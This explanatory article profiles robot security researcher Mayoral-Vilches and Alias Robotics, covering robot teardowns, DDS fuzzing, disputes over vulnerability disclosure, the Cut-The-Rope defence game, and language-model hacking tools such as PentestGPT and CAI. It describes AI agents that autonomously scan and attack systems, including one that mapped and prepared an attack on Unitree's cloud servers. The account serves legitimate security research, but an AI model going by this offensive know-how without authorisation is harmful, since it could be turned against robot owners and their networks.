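Alias next studied the hardware. For *Hacking planned obsolescense in robotics, towards security-oriented robot teardown*, Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues (2021) dismantled three robots: the UR3, its successor the UR3e, and the MiR100, a wheeled transport robot from another Danish company, Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). The American company Teradyne owned both manufacturers. One co-author worked at the security company Trend Micro.

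A teardown shows which chips a robot contains and how its internal networks connect them, so researchers can see what an attacker could reach from each part. In the UR3, the team found that the safety functions ran on a chip that its manufacturer described as unsuitable for safety-critical systems. This is a reason to question the design, but it does not show that the safety functions failed. In the MiR100, the team found a way to protect the safety controller from the rest of the robot by placing an ordinary firewall in front of it. This reduced the risk from one known flaw without changing MiR's software.

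The paper reports more than 100 security flaws found in the three robots over two years, 17 of which received new CVE numbers. The abstract of *Small Wonder*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives "more than 90" for the same work, while the slides by Mayoral-Vilches (2021) repeat the higher figure. Both totals reflect the company's examination of the robots' software during those two years as well as the teardowns.

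The teardowns also led the team to allege planned obsolescence, the deliberate shortening of a product's useful life. The UR3 and UR3e arms had similar electronics, but small changes stopped owners from combining an old controller with a new arm. The team got around these changes with parts costing less than €30. It also criticised both manufacturers for supplying spare parts only to certified companies, and called for a "right to repair" in robotics.

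The cheap fix is good evidence that the two generations could have worked together. It is weaker evidence of the manufacturer's motive, since companies also change connectors and circuits for engineering reasons, and the team does not report asking Universal Robots for an explanation. The link with security is clearer, because owners who can open and modify a robot can add protection that the manufacturer doesn't provide, as the team did with the firewall.

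### The DDS study

A flaw in DDS, the messaging software beneath ROS 2, can affect many kinds of machine, not just one make of arm. Alias joined other security researchers in examining six versions of DDS from different suppliers. The researchers first wrote a program that could read and construct DDS messages. They then used fuzzing, a method of feeding software large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Where a supplier did not publish its source code, they worked from the compiled program.

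The study led to 13 new CVE numbers. One flaw, which the researchers found almost by accident, let an attacker use DDS software to direct unwanted traffic at another computer. Another let malformed configuration data corrupt the memory of Cyclone DDS, one of the open-source versions.

The team also searched the internet for DDS systems that replied to unsolicited messages, and found them in 34 countries. Such systems normally belong on private networks, so any reply suggested that someone had misconfigured them. Other industries also use DDS, so the figure is weak evidence about robots in particular. Only some of the exposed systems were vulnerable.

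### The dispute over disclosure

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer before the public, but they disagree about how long to wait in between. Alias gave manufacturers 90 days, a policy it modelled on Google's Project Zero, and then published whether or not a fix was ready. Mayoral-Vilches argued in his thesis that manufacturers without a deadline have little reason to hurry, while their customers keep using robots that someone else may already know how to attack.

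The main objection to publishing flaws is that it also informs attackers, and robots are hard to update quickly. According to a comparison in the thesis, owners keep robots for ten years or more and very rarely install patches. Ninety days may therefore be long enough for a manufacturer to write a fix but too short for most factories to install it. Alias partly addressed this objection by withholding its attack code from the general public.

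Universal Robots was the main test of the policy. Alias emailed the company about flaws in 2019 and, by its own account, received no substantial answer. That December, it presented Akerbeltz at a robotics conference in Stuttgart with company representatives in the audience. According to the Akerbeltz paper, they replied that the robot "is designed to be open" and that Alias was merely disabling features. A product manager had earlier said that this openness helped other companies build on the robots. It does help them, but a robot can give those companies access and still require a password from everyone else.

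At the end of March 2020, Alias began publishing the flaws. Alias Robotics' *week of universal robots bugs exposing insecurity* reports 86 in five days, with 76% rated high or critical. All 14 flaws from the second day were in general-purpose software that Universal Robots had included but not kept up to date, such as Python and the Bash command line. One had been public since 2016. This is good evidence of poor maintenance, but one outdated program can add many entries to the list without adding as many practical ways to attack the robot. Other flaws were specific to the product. Dieber, from the Austrian group, reported that a service called the Dashboard Server let anyone on the robot's network start and stop its programs without logging in.

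Alias Robotics also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It urged owners to buy existing security products and offered the attack code to researchers through alurity, its own licensed toolbox. At the time of Akerbeltz, it had been developing a protection system for the same robots.

A similar week focused on MiR's robots followed in June 2020. In the thesis, Mayoral-Vilches criticised MiR for treating robot security like ordinary office computer security, and showed that both manufacturers had left publicly known flaws unfixed for more than a year. ABB had fixed some flaws within 14 days but took more than four years on average.

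These accounts come almost entirely from Alias, which makes them weak evidence of what the manufacturers fixed. They include no reply from MiR, and they disagree about whether Universal Robots responded to the flaws IOActive reported. The 2020 post says the company never had, while the Akerbeltz paper says its representatives had announced patches in 2018, but that Alias still found several of those flaws in the robot it tested.

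Mayoral-Vilches also criticised Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS. Its 2020 disclosure policy for ROS 2 set no deadline and, he wrote, left out relevant advice from the project's own security group. He called this approach "vendor-centric", meaning that it put the software's maker ahead of its users. Alias and its partners bypassed the policy for the DDS flaws and went to national computer emergency teams. Open Robotics responded that the DDS suppliers were responsible. The suppliers did have to repair their own code, but ROS 2 uses DDS by default, so its users had good reason to expect a warning from Open Robotics too.

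Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 Universal Robots itself publicly announced a critical flaw in the Dashboard Server, the service Dieber had reported on six years earlier. The company rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and told customers to install an updated version.

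## The doctorate, automated hacking and his present role

Finding flaws by hand is slow, and a new model or a software update can make much of the work obsolete. In 2020 Mayoral-Vilches began a doctorate at the University of Klagenfurt to automate the search. In the preface to his thesis, he said he aimed to lay the groundwork for an artificial intelligence that could hack robots better than any human.

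His supervisors were Stefan Rass, a mathematician who worked on security and game theory (the study of decisions whose results depend on what an opponent does), and Martin Pinzger, whose field was software engineering. SEGRES, a research grant to Alias, paid for part of the work. The thesis's title page gives the dates 2018–2025, probably counting from his move into robot security, and he dated the preface July 2025. His speaker profile on Sessionize, a site for conference organisers, lists the doctorate among his degrees, but neither the thesis nor the profile gives the date of the award.

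*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* brings together papers he wrote with many colleagues, including those on ransomware, teardowns and DDS. It also includes the hardware papers because encryption and other protections use computing time that a robot needs for its work.

He hypothesised that attacking robots to find their flaws deals with their complexity better than a defensive approach does. He also hypothesised that a fully automatic system built on machine learning and game theory would solve the main problem with attacking them, which is that skilled testers are too scarce and expensive to examine every robot.

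The system he designed, called Malism, has three working parts:

1. ExploitFlow, a software library, records the state of the target after each action. The records build up into a map of the routes an attacker could take.
2. A game called Cut-The-Rope uses the map to work out which routes matter most.
3. PentestGPT, which uses a large language model, turns a chosen route into a series of steps. The results go back to ExploitFlow, which updates the map.

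A fourth part, PentestPerf, is a set of test targets for comparing systems of this kind.

In *ExploitFlow, cyber security exploitation routes for Game Theory and AI research*, Mayoral Vilches, Deng and colleagues (2023) also tried the library with an agent that learned by trial and error. The agent did better than both brute force and a human expert's approach. However, it tended to learn the particular systems it had trained on rather than methods that would work on others, and the data needed to correct this was scarce and expensive to produce. That weakness led the team to language models, which already contain much general knowledge about security.

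### Cut-The-Rope

Suppose an intruder can reach a robot's controller by path A or path B, and the defender has time to check only one path each day. The intruder's probability of success is 0.1 on a checked path, 0.6 on path A if it is unchecked, and 0.4 on path B if it is unchecked.

Always checking A, the more dangerous path, is a mistake, because an intruder who notices the habit will take B and succeed with a chance of 0.4. The defender does better by choosing at random. If the defender checks A with probability $p$, the intruder's chances are

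$$\text{path A: } 0.1p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$$

$$\text{path B: } 0.4p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.3p$$

Checking each path half the time gives an intruder a 0.35 chance on A and 0.25 on B, so a well-informed intruder takes A. Raising $p$, the share of the time A is checked, makes A less attractive and B more so. At $p = 0.625$, the chance is about 0.29 on either path. Knowing the percentages doesn't help the intruder as long as each day's choice is unpredictable.

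Cut-The-Rope applies the same reasoning to an attack graph, a map in which each point is something an intruder might control and each link is a step from one point to the next. The defender assumes an intruder is already inside but cannot see where the intruder is, so the defender plans as if there were one at every possible starting point. Between checks, each intruder moves a random number of steps towards the target. A check on the right part of the path cuts off the intruder, who then has to try again. If any intruder reaches the target, the defender loses for good.

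The game came from earlier work. In *Game-theoretic APT defense*, Rass, König and colleagues (2023) extended it to defenders who return at random times and to attack steps that vary in difficulty, then tried it on two robots. Mayoral-Vilches was the fourth of five authors. By his own account, he supplied the robot case studies and helped judge whether the results made practical sense.

One robot was MARA, the modular arm from his former company. Its attack graph had 11 points and 10 links. The other was the MiR100 transport robot, with 16 points and 24 links. The MiR100's graph also included published ratings of its flaws, so the team could make harder steps less likely to succeed. For comparison, the researchers simulated a defender who checked every point equally often, against an intruder who took the shortest or easiest route. The thesis gives these chances of the intruder reaching the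 target:

| Robot | Timing of checks | Cut-The-Rope | Equal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | Regular | 12.8% | 30.6% |
| MARA | Random | 4.6–7.4% | 11.2–17.8% |
| MiR100 | Regular | 7.7% | 29.8% |
| MiR100 | Random | 2.4–4.1% | 11–19% |

The ranges reflect how often the defender returned. In every case the calculated policy cut the intruder's chance of success by more than half. For MARA with regular checks, the policy put almost all the effort into three points close to the target, because guarding the outer entrances does little against an intruder who is assumed to be past them already.

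The team tested the policies only in simulations on small maps, not by attacking a robot. The method also needs a good map. When the researchers hid some points from the defender to represent flaws known only to the attacker, both policies did worse by roughly the same amount. Converting published severity ratings into chances of success is also uncertain, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledged in the thesis. The calculated policy's large lead is good evidence that it uses limited time better than spreading checks evenly, but experienced defenders seldom spread them evenly, and the team did not compare the policy with a security professional's judgement.

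### PentestGPT

PentestGPT (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was among the first attempts to use chatbots for penetration testing. Its developers began by measuring what the language models of 2023 could do unaided. They chose 13 practice machines from two training sites for security testers and divided the work of hacking them into 182 smaller tasks. A human expert carried out the model's suggestions without correcting them and reported the results back to it.

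GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were often good at single steps, such as choosing a tool or interpreting its output, but as the conversation grew, they lost track of earlier findings and focused on the latest ones. A tester may need to combine a weakness in a file service with another in a website to break into a system, and the models tended to miss such connections.

The team's solution divides the work as a human team would. One module acts as lead tester, keeping a written tree of completed work, findings and remaining tasks, and choosing the next task. A second turns that task into detailed instructions. A third shortens the long output of security tools so that important findings don't get lost. Each module has its own conversation with the language model, and only the tree has to record the whole test.

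The tree proved the most important part. Without the module that maintained it, the system completed only 53.6% as many of the smaller tasks as the full version and did worse than GPT-4 alone. Removing the module that shortened the output made much less difference.

With GPT-4, PentestGPT broke into six of the seven easy machines, two of the four medium ones and neither of the hard ones. GPT-4 alone broke into four easy machines and one medium one. The paper's best-known figure, a 228.6% increase in completed tasks, compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 (138 tasks) with GPT-3.5 alone (42 tasks), so it combines the benefit of the new design with that of a better model. The design alone raised the total from 87 to 138 with GPT-4 (58.6%) and from 42 to 50 with GPT-3.5 (19%).

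The team also tried ten machines from a current public challenge, whose solutions the models were unlikely to have seen in training. PentestGPT solved five of them, four easy and one medium, according to the individual entries in the published paper's table. The table's total is six, however, and the paper gives four in its introduction and five in its discussion. In the text of his thesis, Mayoral-Vilches counted eight, three easy and five medium, while the total in his table is six. The team counted a machine as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and 17 of the 50 attempts did.

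The language model cost $131.50 for all ten machines. The paper's average of $21.90 per target comes from dividing that total by six, and with five solved machines the average is $26.30. Neither average includes the time of the person who carried out the instructions.

The 2024 paper *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* criticized the human operator's role in PentestGPT. It described a demonstration in which the operator worked out, without the system's help, that a firewall was blocking a tool. The paper concluded that human intelligence had played some part in PentestGPT's success, but could not determine how much.

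The published paper marks Gelei Deng and Yi Liu of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore as equal lead authors and lists Mayoral-Vilches third. Rass and Pinzger are also authors. In his thesis, Mayoral-Vilches said he was one of the top two contributors and co-led the software and the security method. The two accounts are compatible if he was counting contributions to the code.

The paper won a Distinguished Artifact Award at USENIX Security, a major academic conference, in August 2024. According to NTU's *USENIX Security 2024 Distinguished Artifact Award* (2024), these awards are for the software and other material that researchers submit for review after the conference accepts their paper. The award is therefore good evidence that others could use and check the team's work, but weaker evidence of how well the system hacks.

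By late 2026, AI agents could carry out a penetration test from start to finish. That August, Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) described a new version of the software that runs the tools and chooses what to try next without human involvement.

### How far the thesis proved its case

Mayoral-Vilches did not compare attack with defence directly. The closest study in the thesis, Cut-The-Rope, compared two ways of defending. In a direct test, two teams might get the same budget and identical robots. One would look for flaws and repair them, while the other would add standard protections. A third team would then attack both sets of robots to see which held out better.

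The thesis does show that attacking robots turns up serious flaws that their makers had missed or left unfixed, which is a strong argument for including attacks in a robot's security work. It does not establish that attacks should come before encryption, access control or firewalls, and his own work on SROS2 and on the MiR100's safety controller shows how useful those defences can be. Cut-The-Rope suggests that the contrast between attack and defence is partly artificial, since it uses an attacker's point of view to decide where to defend.

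The second hypothesis has more support, but not for the complete system he described. PentestGPT made a tester's work cheaper and could guide someone through easy and some medium targets. But a person still had to carry out the steps, and the targets were practice computers, not robots. In the thesis's conclusion, he left to future research both a scalable version of Malism and a demonstration of it working fully on its own. His statement in the preface that he had largely achieved his aim of outperforming humans therefore went beyond the evidence in these chapters.

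### CAI and the humanoid robot

Alias's next system gave the language model control of the tools. In *CAI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) introduced Cybersecurity AI, an open framework for building AI agents that carry out security tasks while a person can supervise and step in. They proposed four levels of autonomy and placed PentestGPT on the second, because it only helped with planning, and CAI on the fourth, because it could also scan, attack and repair. In one example, CAI examined a MiR100 and found that it still had its factory password and showed signs that someone had switched off its protective zones. The paper reports that CAI was on average 11 times faster than humans at capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into prepared systems to find a hidden piece of text, and up to 3,600 times faster at particular tasks. In a live contest against humans,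 it came first among the AI teams and in the top 20 overall, winning $750. The contest is better evidence than the speed figures, because outsiders set the challenges and human teams faced them at the same time. Nine of the paper's 13 authors were Alias employees, and the 3,600 figure describes an exceptional case. They acknowledged that CAI was weaker in longer exercises. They called it open source but described it as free to use for research, which is narrower than open-source licences usually allow.

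In September 2025 Mayoral-Vilches returned to taking robots apart, this time using CAI, in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a study of the G1, a walking robot from the Chinese company Unitree. He dismantled it, studied its software and watched its network traffic. Unitree had protected the robot's settings with two layers of encryption but used fixed keys, so someone with a copy of the files could decrypt them away from the robot. He also found that the G1 stayed connected to outside servers and sent them detailed information about its state, including sound, images and its surroundings, without clearly telling the owner or asking for consent. He then ran a CAI agent on the robot, and the agent mapped Unitree's cloud systems and prepared an attack on them. He called the robot a "trojan horse", which is partly an interpretation. The traffic shows that data left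 the robot, which is reason enough for a hospital or factory to be cautious, but it does not show what Unitree did with the data or whether it meant to spy on anyone. The study covers one model and has one author, so it is weak evidence about humanoid robots in general.

### His role in 2026

Mayoral-Vilches is now Alias's founder and chief science officer, according to the speaker page of Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference. His Sessionize profile gives his title as "Founder and Chief Scientist", and The Org also lists him as chairman. He leads projects that use AI to automate security work, especially on large, complicated systems such as robots, and speaks about them at conferences. His job is still mainly research, as it was during his doctorate. He also invests privately in robotics companies.

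The Sessionize profile also says that ROS 2 powers 95% of the world's commercial robots. It gives no source, and the figure is hard to reconcile with his thesis, which cites a forecast that 55% of commercial robots shipped in 2024 would contain at least one ROS 1 or ROS 2 package.

Alias's recent commitments include an EU grant of about €2.5 million, the second phase of NATO's DIANA programme for new defence technology (September 2026), and the Crossed Swords cyber exercise (November 2026).
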